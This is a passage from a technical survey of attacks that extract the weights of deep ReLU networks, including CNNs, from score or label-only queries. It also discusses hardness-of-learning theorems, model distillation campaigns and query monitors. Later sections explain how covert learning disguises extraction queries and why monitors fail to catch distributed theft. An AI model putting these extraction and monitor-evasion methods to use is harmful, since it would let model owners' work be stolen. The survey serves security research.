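Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested their methods on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network had 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters. They found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

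For each layer, the experiment started with the earlier layers known and the layer's own weights known up to sign, so it did not recover the 1.2 million parameters from scratch. Canales-Martínez and colleagues relied on the 2020 method for the unsigned weights. *Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption about what is known in its own tests.

Their attack runs in polynomial time in the sense that every step takes a polynomial number of operations. They haven't proved that the votes favour the right sign in every network, or that a polynomial number of queries will find a critical point for every unit. They acknowledge that the attack, like most attacks on ciphers, is a heuristic that can fail in unlucky cases. Daniely and Granot prove that their algorithm succeeds for two hidden layers, but only under the conditions described earlier.

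Recovering the unsigned weights was difficult in deep networks too. Sometimes a unit in one layer is never active anywhere on the boundary of a unit in the next layer, so no critical point there reveals the weight between them. Deep layers also tend to have only a few patterns of active units, so critical points of a deeper unit can repeatedly give the same vector, making that unit look like one in the current layer. According to Tang and colleagues, a May 2026 Eurocrypt paper by Liu and others addressed these problems and extended practical extraction from three hidden layers to eight.

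### Folds in the decision boundary

All these attacks need numerical outputs. Under hard-label access, the model returns the same label on both sides of most critical points, so the attacker can't see the slope change. Yi Chen and others published the first hard-label attack on deep networks in 2024. It took exponential time and worked on networks with at most four hidden units.

Later that year, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) claimed a polynomial-time attack. It uses the shape of the decision boundary, the set of inputs where two classes tie. This boundary is flat wherever the network is linear and folds where a unit switches on or off. The attacker finds a point on the boundary by binary search, as with a linear classifier, then follows the boundary until it folds. Further binary searches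 give the direction of the boundary on each side of the fold.

With three inputs, the decision boundary is a folded sheet and each fold is a straight line. Two folds made by the same first-layer unit lie in one plane, where that unit switches on or off. Two unrelated lines in space almost never share a plane, so the attacker can tell which folds belong together and calculate the plane, which gives the unit's weights up to sign. The same method works with more inputs, and for deeper layers once the attacker has recovered the earlier ones.

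To find the sign, the attacker starts at the fold and moves along the decision boundary in both directions until a unit in a later layer switches. This should usually happen sooner on the side where the target unit is active, because the target unit's output also changes there. The attacker again takes a vote over many folds.

Carlini and colleagues reported extracting all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers, three of 256 units and one of 64. An outsider could not have run this experiment because, as Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Carlini and colleagues calculated the directions of the decision boundary from the model's own weights and directly observed which units had switched.

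The reported running time also left out the time needed to compare every pair of folds. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged this and estimated that a straightforward version of the comparison would take weeks for a million folds. But Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, estimated from timings on a small sample that the original test would need about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, to group 100,000 folds for the first layer alone.

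### Units that never switch off

Slow comparisons can be made faster, but *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) raises a more basic objection. The attack can recover a unit only if it finds folds where that unit switches, and some units almost never switch.

The unit r(h1 + h2 + 1) in the earlier example with two hidden layers never switches between active and inactive. Units in deeper layers can receive only a more restricted set of values. In accurate trained networks, Ito and colleagues found units that stayed active, or inactive, through very large numbers of queries. The number of queries needed to see some units switch grew exponentially with depth.

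A unit that never becomes active doesn't hinder the attack, because it contributes nothing to the output. A unit that is always active contributes to every later layer, and the attacker can't recover those layers correctly without its contribution. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had reported always-active units only in freshly initialised networks, not in trained ones, so their frequency seems to vary between networks.

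Ito and colleagues recover these units from the layer above. Suppose a hidden unit always outputs p = 2h1 + h2 + 5. One unit in the next layer multiplies p by 3, and another multiplies it by −1. Their boundaries contain the unexplained terms 6h1 + 3h2 and −2h1 − h2. Both are multiples of 2h1 + h2, which shows that one unit is missing and gives its weights up to scale. The copy treats the missing unit as a linear function and gives the same labels as the original unless the unit switches off.

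The 2025 paper gives experimental evidence that one attack for stealing such networks through labels takes exponential time, and it describes a way to avoid the problem. It doesn't show that every such attack must take exponential time.

### What the papers of August and September 2026 settle

Until recently, sign recovery was the weakest part of the hard-label attack. Tang and colleagues measured the walking method on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 64 units. In most of the deeper layers, a single vote was right only about 53 percent of the time. At that rate, 200 independent votes give the correct majority about 80 percent of the time. Some of the wrong answers also appeared reliable, so the attacker couldn't just recheck the doubtful ones. To be sure of finding every sign, the attacker would have had to try up to 2^52 combinations, which made the attack exponential again.

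Two groups independently found a better test. On the inactive side of a fold, the direction of the decision boundary is a mixture of the weights of the other active units. On the active side, it is the same mixture plus the target unit's own weights, so it should line up more closely with those weights, in either the same or the opposite direction. The attacker already knows both boundary directions and the unsigned weights, and can therefore check this by calculation alone.

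Tang and colleagues' version was correct about 70 percent of the time in the deeper layers. Its mistakes were mostly among the least certain signs, so they could return to the linear equations that usually fail beyond the first few layers. Removing the units that the votes confidently marked as inactive left few enough unknowns to solve for the rest. They recovered all 512 signs of the CIFAR-10 network and all 320 signs of a digit classifier with four hidden layers. As in the 2023 experiment, they assumed that the attacker already had the earlier layers and the unsigned weights. For the CIFAR-10 network, they also calculated the boundary directions from the model's weights, so their query count for it is an estimate.

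Ito and colleagues' 2026 version corrects for the fact that a trained network's weight vectors tend to point in similar directions. They tested it on 510 units in layers two to five of a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, using 50 folds per unit. Their method recovered the correct sign for 506 units, compared with 337 for the walking method on the same folds.

Chen and colleagues dealt with the slow comparisons by calculating an approximate weight vector for each fold and grouping the folds whose vectors are nearly parallel. This reduced the estimated 94 years to about six hours, although the experiment still used the model's internals to find the folds. On a smaller network, with four hidden layers of 64 units, they used only labels throughout and recovered the unsigned weights of the first two layers and of 26 units in the third.

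Ito and colleagues were the first to report a complete attack on trained deep ReLU networks using only labels. They attacked four classifiers of handwritten digits or clothing, each with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, and recovered every unit except those active on at most 1 percent of random inputs. To rule out false units, they predicted where else a candidate should fold the decision boundary and checked whether it did. When they could find no fold that revealed a weight, they used the 2025 method of looking at the next layer.

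Their copies gave the same label as the original on 98.5 to 100 percent of 100,000 Gaussian noise inputs, but a unit that is almost always inactive on noise might matter for real pictures. The copy with 98.5 percent agreement wasn't missing any units, so its errors probably came from limited numerical precision.

Carlini and colleagues also added a labels-only attack to their 2024 paper, on a network with three hidden layers of 32 units. But they constructed that network instead of training it. Its weight vectors are perpendicular to one another and each unit is active on about half of all inputs, which makes the signs much easier to find.

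The 2026 papers show that labels can be enough to recover a trained deep network, but not whether the number of queries required is polynomial in the depth. Ito and colleagues used 20 times as many queries for six hidden layers as for four (106 billion versus 5.3 billion) because they collected 400,000 folds instead of 20,000. Two depths are too few to distinguish polynomial from exponential growth. None of their four networks had a unit that was always active, so the experiment didn't test the problem with such units that they had raised in 2025.

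### Unknown architectures and other kinds of network

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the number and width of the network's layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen et al., 2026) removes this assumption for networks that return numerical outputs. In one of its methods, the attacker guesses that a layer has one unit, then two, and so on. For each guess, the attacker tries to change the input of one unit while keeping the inputs of the other known units fixed. If the guess is right, the output stays the same when this change moves the unit to its inactive side. If the guess is too low, the undiscovered units also change, and the output changes whichever way the attacker moves the unit's input.

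This test works only when no layer is wider than the one before it. For other networks, the attacker can overestimate the number of units and recover the next layer, where the weights on the nonexistent units all come out as zero. To recognise the last hidden layer, the attacker checks whether g, the effect of the later layers, is the same at every critical point of a unit. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 units, Shen and colleagues recovered the architecture and all the weights in 44 minutes. In some other experiments, they supplied the correct signs.

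Convolutional networks apply the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image. Each position acts like a unit whose weights are zero outside a small patch, so the attacks on fully connected networks largely carry over. Many convolutional networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Max pooling creates additional critical points where two values tie, and each one gives a linear equation for the kernel's weights.

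Chen and colleagues used labels alone to recover both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small classic network, in under 13 hours. The two layers have only 2,550 weights, excluding biases. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* that the attacker doesn't need to know the architecture here either. They recovered the architecture of every network they tested, both from numerical outputs and from labels. The positions of the zeros in a recovered weight vector reveal the size of the kernel and how far it moves at each step.

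The methods also extend to other piecewise linear units, such as leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope where a ReLU is flat. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid have no critical points to search for. Liu and colleagues cite separate attacks on some networks with other activation functions.

### Precision, depth and large models

This table compares the main experiments. "Numbers" means full numerical outputs, and 8 × 256 means eight hidden layers of 256 units.

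| Attack | Inputs; hidden layers | Replies | Recovered | Queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 784; 128 | Numbers | All weights | 3 million | Outputs within 4·10^−8 |
| Same | 40; 20, 10, 10 | Numbers | All weights | 230,000 | Outputs within 9·10^−8 |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | 3,072; 8 × 256 | Numbers | Signs only | About 200 critical points per unit | All 2,048 correct |
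| Shen and colleagues, 2026 | 784; 2 × 64 | Numbers | Architecture and all weights | 8.4 million | Outputs within 1.3·10^−8 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 64; 4 × 64 | Labels | Unsigned weights of two layers and part of a third | Up to 4.9 billion per layer | Weights within 2·10^−11 |
| Same | LeNet-5 | Labels | Both convolutional layers | 2.1 billion | Weights within 1.3·10^−11 |
| Tang and colleagues, 2026 | 64; 3 × 96, 32 | Labels | Signs only | 440 million | All 320 correct |
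| Same | 192; 8 × 64 | Labels | Signs only | 2.4 billion (estimate) | All 512 correct |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 784; 4 × 16 | Labels | All units | 5.3 billion | 98.5% and 100% of labels agree |
| Same | 784; 6 × 16 | Labels | All but a few rarely active units | 106 billion | 99.7% and 99.9% of labels agree |

Hiding the scores is a much stronger defence here than it was for logistic models. The complete attacks on digit classifiers with numerical outputs took between 30 and 150 queries per parameter. Without scores, Ito and colleagues' attack on a network with six hidden layers took about 7.5 million queries per parameter. The network had about 14,000 parameters, so the attack would cost more than $10 million at Amazon's 2016 price. Nearly all the queries were used to find folds, at about 265,000 queries per fold.

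The attacks also depend on precise arithmetic. As with one hidden layer, rounding the outputs to three decimals forces the attacker to take steps of at least 0.1. If a line crosses the boundaries of 2,048 units within a distance of 100, the critical points are on average 0.05 apart, so a step would typically cross two or more of them. Depth makes this worse, because errors in the recovered layers carry over into the next. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found 64-bit arithmetic sufficient for eight hidden layers but expected that much deeper networks might need more.

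An owner could also build a network to resist these attacks, for example by hiding a pseudorandom function in it. Carlini and colleagues' 2024 paper explicitly excludes networks built to resist attack.

Large language models are far outside the range of these experiments. They have billions of parameters, and they accept only tokens, so an attacker can't make tiny changes to the input. Many of them use smooth activation functions, which have no critical points. Attention multiplies together values that depend on the input, so the model isn't piecewise linear even if its other units are ReLUs. These models also contain skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and the 2023 attack assumes a network without them.

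## Why hardness proofs do not protect trained models

The owner of a neural network might take comfort from the hardness theorems and reason like this:

1. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient attacker can copy every deep ReLU network.
2. My model is a deep ReLU network.
3. Therefore, no efficient attacker can copy my model.

A proof that a class of models is hard to steal does not show that every model in the class is hard to steal. Similarly, no known efficient algorithm factors every whole number, but half of all whole numbers, including 1,000,000, are even and therefore divisible by 2. To rely on the hardness theorems, a model's owner would also have to show that the model resembles the hard members of the class, and that the thief needs the kind of copy the theorems rule out.

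### Most random networks are easy

Researchers can study typical networks by choosing the weights at random. In *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable*, Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) fix an input distribution on a sphere, then draw each weight from a normal distribution whose variance is 1 divided by the number of inputs to its layer, a standard way to set weights before training. They prove that, for any fixed number of hidden layers and any fixed error, a polynomial-time algorithm can copy such networks from random examples, on average over the weights, if the layers are wide enough.

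The proof replaces each unit with a polynomial. When the weights are random, the sum that enters a first-layer unit follows a bell curve. On such sums, the quadratic 0.2 + 0.5t + 0.2t² approximates max(0, t) with an average squared error of just over 2 percent of the unit's average squared output. In a random network with one hidden layer, replacing every unit this way changes the output by about 15 percent of its typical size. The result is a quadratic function of the inputs, and for 784 inputs it has about 308,000 coefficients, which linear regression can estimate from random examples.

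With h hidden layers and polynomials of degree n, the whole network becomes a polynomial of degree n^h, and errors in each layer carry over to the next. The general guarantee is therefore far from practical. For an error of 10 percent in a ReLU network, the theorem's formula gives a degree of about 4 million with one hidden layer and 10^26 with two. This degree appears in the exponent of the running time. However, a much lower degree can give a rough copy of a shallow network, as the quadratic shows. Daniely and colleagues also show that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, can do the learning.

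*On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) proves that the learnability of random networks falls exponentially with depth when each unit outputs only the sign of its summed inputs. In its experiments, standard training methods learned shallow random networks but did much worse on deeper ones.

A large number of inputs doesn't by itself make a network hard to learn. *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2020) gives an algorithm that learns bias-free networks from Gaussian examples. For a fixed number of units, its running time grows as the square of the number of inputs. Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs but its first layer responds to only three directions. The algorithm keeps the examples with unusually large outputs. Because the network outputs 0 at the origin and changes at a limited rate, these examples must lie unusually far out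 along the relevant directions. They are more spread out than ordinary Gaussian noise in at least one relevant direction and look exactly like noise in all the irrelevant ones. This difference reveals a relevant direction, and refined versions of the step find the rest. The algorithm then searches through small networks that use only those directions. Its running time is exponential in the size of the network, so it is not a practical attack on large models.

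None of these theorems proves that trained networks are easy to copy. Training moves the weights away from their random starting values, so a trained network may belong to the minority on which the first algorithm fails.

### Hardness that survives small changes

The owner could reply that hardness doesn't depend on unusual weights. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) shows that a network can still be hard to learn after a little random noise is added to every weight and bias. The proof covers networks with two hidden layers and a further ReLU on the output, learned from random Gaussian examples.

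Like the 2021 hardness result for DNF, the proof assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist. In one candidate that Daniely and Vardi discuss, each output bit is the XOR of a few bits of a short random seed with the majority vote of a few others. The seed is hidden in the network, and each relevant input specifies a short list of seed positions. The network outputs a positive number if the generator's bit for those positions is 0, and outputs 0 if the bit is 1.

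The construction leaves a margin for noise. The units that test for a 1 all receive sums of at most −1 if the bit is 0, and at least one of them receives a sum of at least 2 if the bit is 1. Noise that shifts every sum by at most 1/2 therefore can't change which case applies. An active test unit also pushes the final sum below zero, so the output ReLU returns exactly 0, however the noise has changed that unit's weights. The weights that depend on the seed therefore never affect the size of the output. The reduction works because someone who has the generator's output but not the seed can still label examples just as the noisy network would.

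But the result concerns random examples, and an attacker with queries could find the seed. The paper doesn't describe this attack, but it follows from the construction. The attacker finds two lists of positions that give different bits, then changes one list into the other, one position at a time, until the bit flips. If the rest of the list is then held fixed, the reply depends only on the seed bit at the position in the last slot changed. Trying other positions in that slot shows which seed bits are equal, so about one query per bit determines the seed, up to swapping all the 0s and 1s. Daniely and colleagues note that earlier hardness results for particular input distributions, which include the six-layer theorem for queries, don't cover noisy weights.

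Networks with fully random weights can also be hard to learn under some input distributions. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, Daniely and Vardi (2020) consider networks with n inputs and one hidden layer of about (log n)² units. They clip the summed output to lie between 0 and 1, and draw the weights from a normal or uniform distribution, or as random signs. They show that if no efficient algorithm can refute random constraint formulas, the assumption used earlier for DNF, then no efficient algorithm can learn most of these networks under every input distribution. No property shared by most random weight choices could then guarantee efficient learning for arbitrary inputs.

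The 2020 result doesn't contradict the 2023 theorem on random networks. The 2023 theorem fixes the input distribution first and assumes the weights are independent of it, while the 2020 result lets an adversary choose the inputs after seeing the weights. Real models fit neither description, because customers don't choose their inputs to frustrate a thief and training adapts the weights to the data. Queries again make recovery possible if the weights come from a continuous distribution, because the clipping has no effect close to the origin and an attacker can search there for critical points.

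Real data might also make learning easier because it has structure. Researchers often suppose that images lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) shows that this structure makes learning easier if a polynomial number of samples covers the manifold, so that nearly every input lies close to a sample. A copy can then answer each new input with the original network's output on the nearest stored sample. If the network's output changes by at most 5 per unit of distance and the nearest sample is within 0.01, the error is at most 0.05.

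Low dimension and gentle curvature alone aren't enough to make networks learnable. A one-dimensional curve can wind past exponentially many corners of a high-dimensional cube without bending sharply, so samples cover only a tiny part of it. Kiani and colleagues use such curves to extend hardness results for learning functions of bits to networks with one hidden layer. They think real data probably falls between the learnable and hard cases, with a dimension that varies from place to place. Whether networks are always learnable on such data remains open.

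### What gradient descent could have found

A trained network also differs from the networks in the proofs because gradient descent found its weights from examples. Some feasible computation can therefore learn the task it performs on the training distribution. No efficient algorithm can learn a PRF, so training on ordinary data is very unlikely to produce a network that behaves like one on ordinary inputs, unless the owner deliberately builds one in.

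A thief may be able to copy a trained model by repeating its training. If the original and the thief's model are each wrong on 5 percent of inputs, they disagree on at most 10 percent. But the thief needs similar data and a similar computing budget, which are the costs that theft is supposed to avoid. The owner's data may be private, and a training run that takes polynomial time may still cost more than the thief can afford. The thief can use queries to have the target label inputs, but still has to obtain those inputs and pay for the computing.

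Retraining also does not reproduce the same function. The two models in the example could make entirely different mistakes, because mistakes depend on chance details such as the initial weights and the order of the training data. The target's training run shows that gradient descent can learn the task, but not that it can learn the target's particular mistakes, even from the target's replies. An attacker who wants a faithful copy to study might need those mistakes, while a competitor would rather avoid them. The argument also provides little evidence about inputs far from the training data, because training does not force the network's behavior there to be learnable.

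A thief isn't limited to gradient descent. Chen and colleagues point out that their algorithm efficiently learns some networks that gradient-based methods provably can't. So even if the owner could show that gradient descent fails to copy a model, another method might succeed.

The owner could plant a pseudorandom function (PRF) in the model, for example by adding 0.001 times the output of a protected PRF network to every prediction. Copying the altered model exactly would then be as hard as predicting the PRF. But a thief who copied only the original network would still be within 0.001 of the altered model on every input. To deprive the thief of anything valuable, the owner would have to let the PRF change predictions that customers care about, which would make the model worse for those customers too.

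### Copies that work on ordinary inputs

A thief who wants a useful product may not need close agreement with the target. The usual approach is distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that its models were distilled through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and one by Google of a campaign against its models with more than 100,000 prompts. A joint advisory by US government agencies also describes campaigns on an industrial scale.

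The two figures are the companies' own, and outsiders can't easily check them. They also measure only the size of the campaigns, not how good the resulting models were. Still, 100,000 prompts is about a million times fewer than the 106 billion queries that Ito and colleagues needed to recover a network with 14,000 parameters from its labels. The two attacks have very different goals, and a thief who doesn't want the parameters has no reason to make the extra queries needed to recover them.

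Khilar also ran small distillation experiments, with 3,000 queries per simulated campaign, and tested the resulting models on school mathematics problems. Campaigns that escaped all of Khilar's detectors produced at most 42 percent of the improvement that an easily detected campaign did. The models learned from answers in existing datasets, not from a live target, so the experiments measure how well a skill transfers to a weak model, not how closely that model matches a particular original. Hardness theorems concern agreement with the target, so higher scores on such tests don't conflict with them.

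### Turning hardness into a defence

Hardness of learning from random examples might still protect a model if the owner could restrict every customer to random inputs. Decision trees are a candidate, because the known polynomial-time attacks on them need queries. A monitor could block any account that submits pairs of queries with a long shared ending, which the Kushilevitz–Mansour algorithm uses. Random inputs would rarely trigger the block, since the chance that any two of a million random 100-bit inputs share their last 50 bits is only about one in 2,000.

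In 2023 Ari Karchmer gave a general definition of monitors meant to detect theft from the distribution of a client's queries. A monitor is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it detects and stops clients who are extracting the model. Karchmer shows that a monitor with both properties would give provable security, assuming that the model class is hard on average to learn from random examples. The definition covers a wide range of existing defences. According to *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), detectors such as PRADA and SEAT inspect only the queries and can't take into account the replies or the thief's training procedure.

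Karchmer's main theorem shows that, for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute, no efficient monitor that meets a basic form of completeness can also be sound. The theorem assumes that LPN is hard even for subexponential-time algorithms. The proof relies on an attack whose queries no efficient program can distinguish from those of an honest client who sends random inputs. A monitor that accepted the honest client but usually rejected the attacker would distinguish their queries, so an efficient monitor has to let both through.

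### Queries that look like random examples

Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, introduced attacks of this kind for a different purpose. They imagine a biologist whose experiments are public. She wants to choose experiments that teach her how a molecule's structure affects its activity, while observers learn no more than they could from random experiments. This goal makes sense only for classes that are hard to learn from random examples, since otherwise the observers could learn the function anyway. According to Canetti and Karchmer, the earlier query algorithms that they knew of let anyone who saw the queries and replies learn the function too.

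Their simplest case is a noisy parity. Suppose the secret subset contains about 100 of 10,000 bits, and 1 percent of the replies are wrong. To find out whether bit i belongs to the subset, an attacker could query the string whose only 1 is in position i, but that string would look suspicious. The following scheme disguises it, with all additions modulo 2:

1. Query 10,000 random strings and store the replies.
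2. Pick about 100 of these strings at random and add them together, then flip each bit of the sum with probability 1 percent. Call the result a mask.
3. Add the suspicious string to the mask and query the total.
4. Add the reply to the stored replies for the 100 chosen strings.

The parity of a sum of strings is the sum of their parities, so without errors everything would cancel except the answer for bit i. Errors come from wrong replies and from flipped mask bits that belong to the subset. With these errors, the result is correct only about 50.9 percent of the time, but a majority vote over roughly 100,000 fresh masks makes a wrong answer very unlikely. Finding the whole subset takes about a billion queries, which counts as polynomial but is hardly practical.

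Each bit of the mask is the parity of a hidden selection of known random bits, flipped 1 percent of the time. The mask is therefore a list of LPN examples in which the secret is the attacker's choice of 100 strings. If LPN is hard at this noise level, no efficient observer can tell the mask from a random string, and adding a fixed string to the mask doesn't change this. The attacker can also prepare every query in advance, so a monitor can't detect the attack by checking whether queries depend on earlier replies.

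Canetti and Karchmer extend covert learning to the Fourier coefficients of parities of few bits, and then to decision trees. They also give versions that detect whether an intermediary has altered the replies, if the learner has some trustworthy random examples. *Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) studies a weaker requirement, in which the learner divides its queries among k servers and any k − 1 of them together learn no more than random examples would reveal. For any constant k, it gives an efficient algorithm for functions with few nonzero Fourier coefficients.

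These disguises work when honest queries look like uniformly random bits, which real customers' inputs do not. Karchmer extended the covert attack to certain other distributions in which the bits are independent, but only for functions that depend on a logarithmic number of bits. Emails and photographs have far more structure than independent bits. The theorem also doesn't cover every model class, or owners who use information other than queries, such as payment records.

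Khilar notes a limit on monitoring ordinary traffic that doesn't depend on cryptography. If honest groups of customers sometimes send queries with exactly the same distribution as a theft campaign, a monitor can't catch the campaign without also flagging those groups. If such a group appears in one week out of ten and the owner tolerates false alarms in 1 percent of weeks, the monitor can catch the campaign in at most 10 percent of the weeks when it runs.

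In tests on real chat logs, monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost none of Khilar's simulated theft campaigns. A monitor that compared accounts caught the simplest ones in 86 to 100 percent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 percent. But it flagged honest customers who ran a standard mathematics test from several accounts about as often as it flagged thieves. The thieves in these tests controlled 14 to 50 percent of the monitored accounts. When they controlled 2.5 percent or less, Khilar found no detector that caught them reliably while keeping false alarms at the intended rate.
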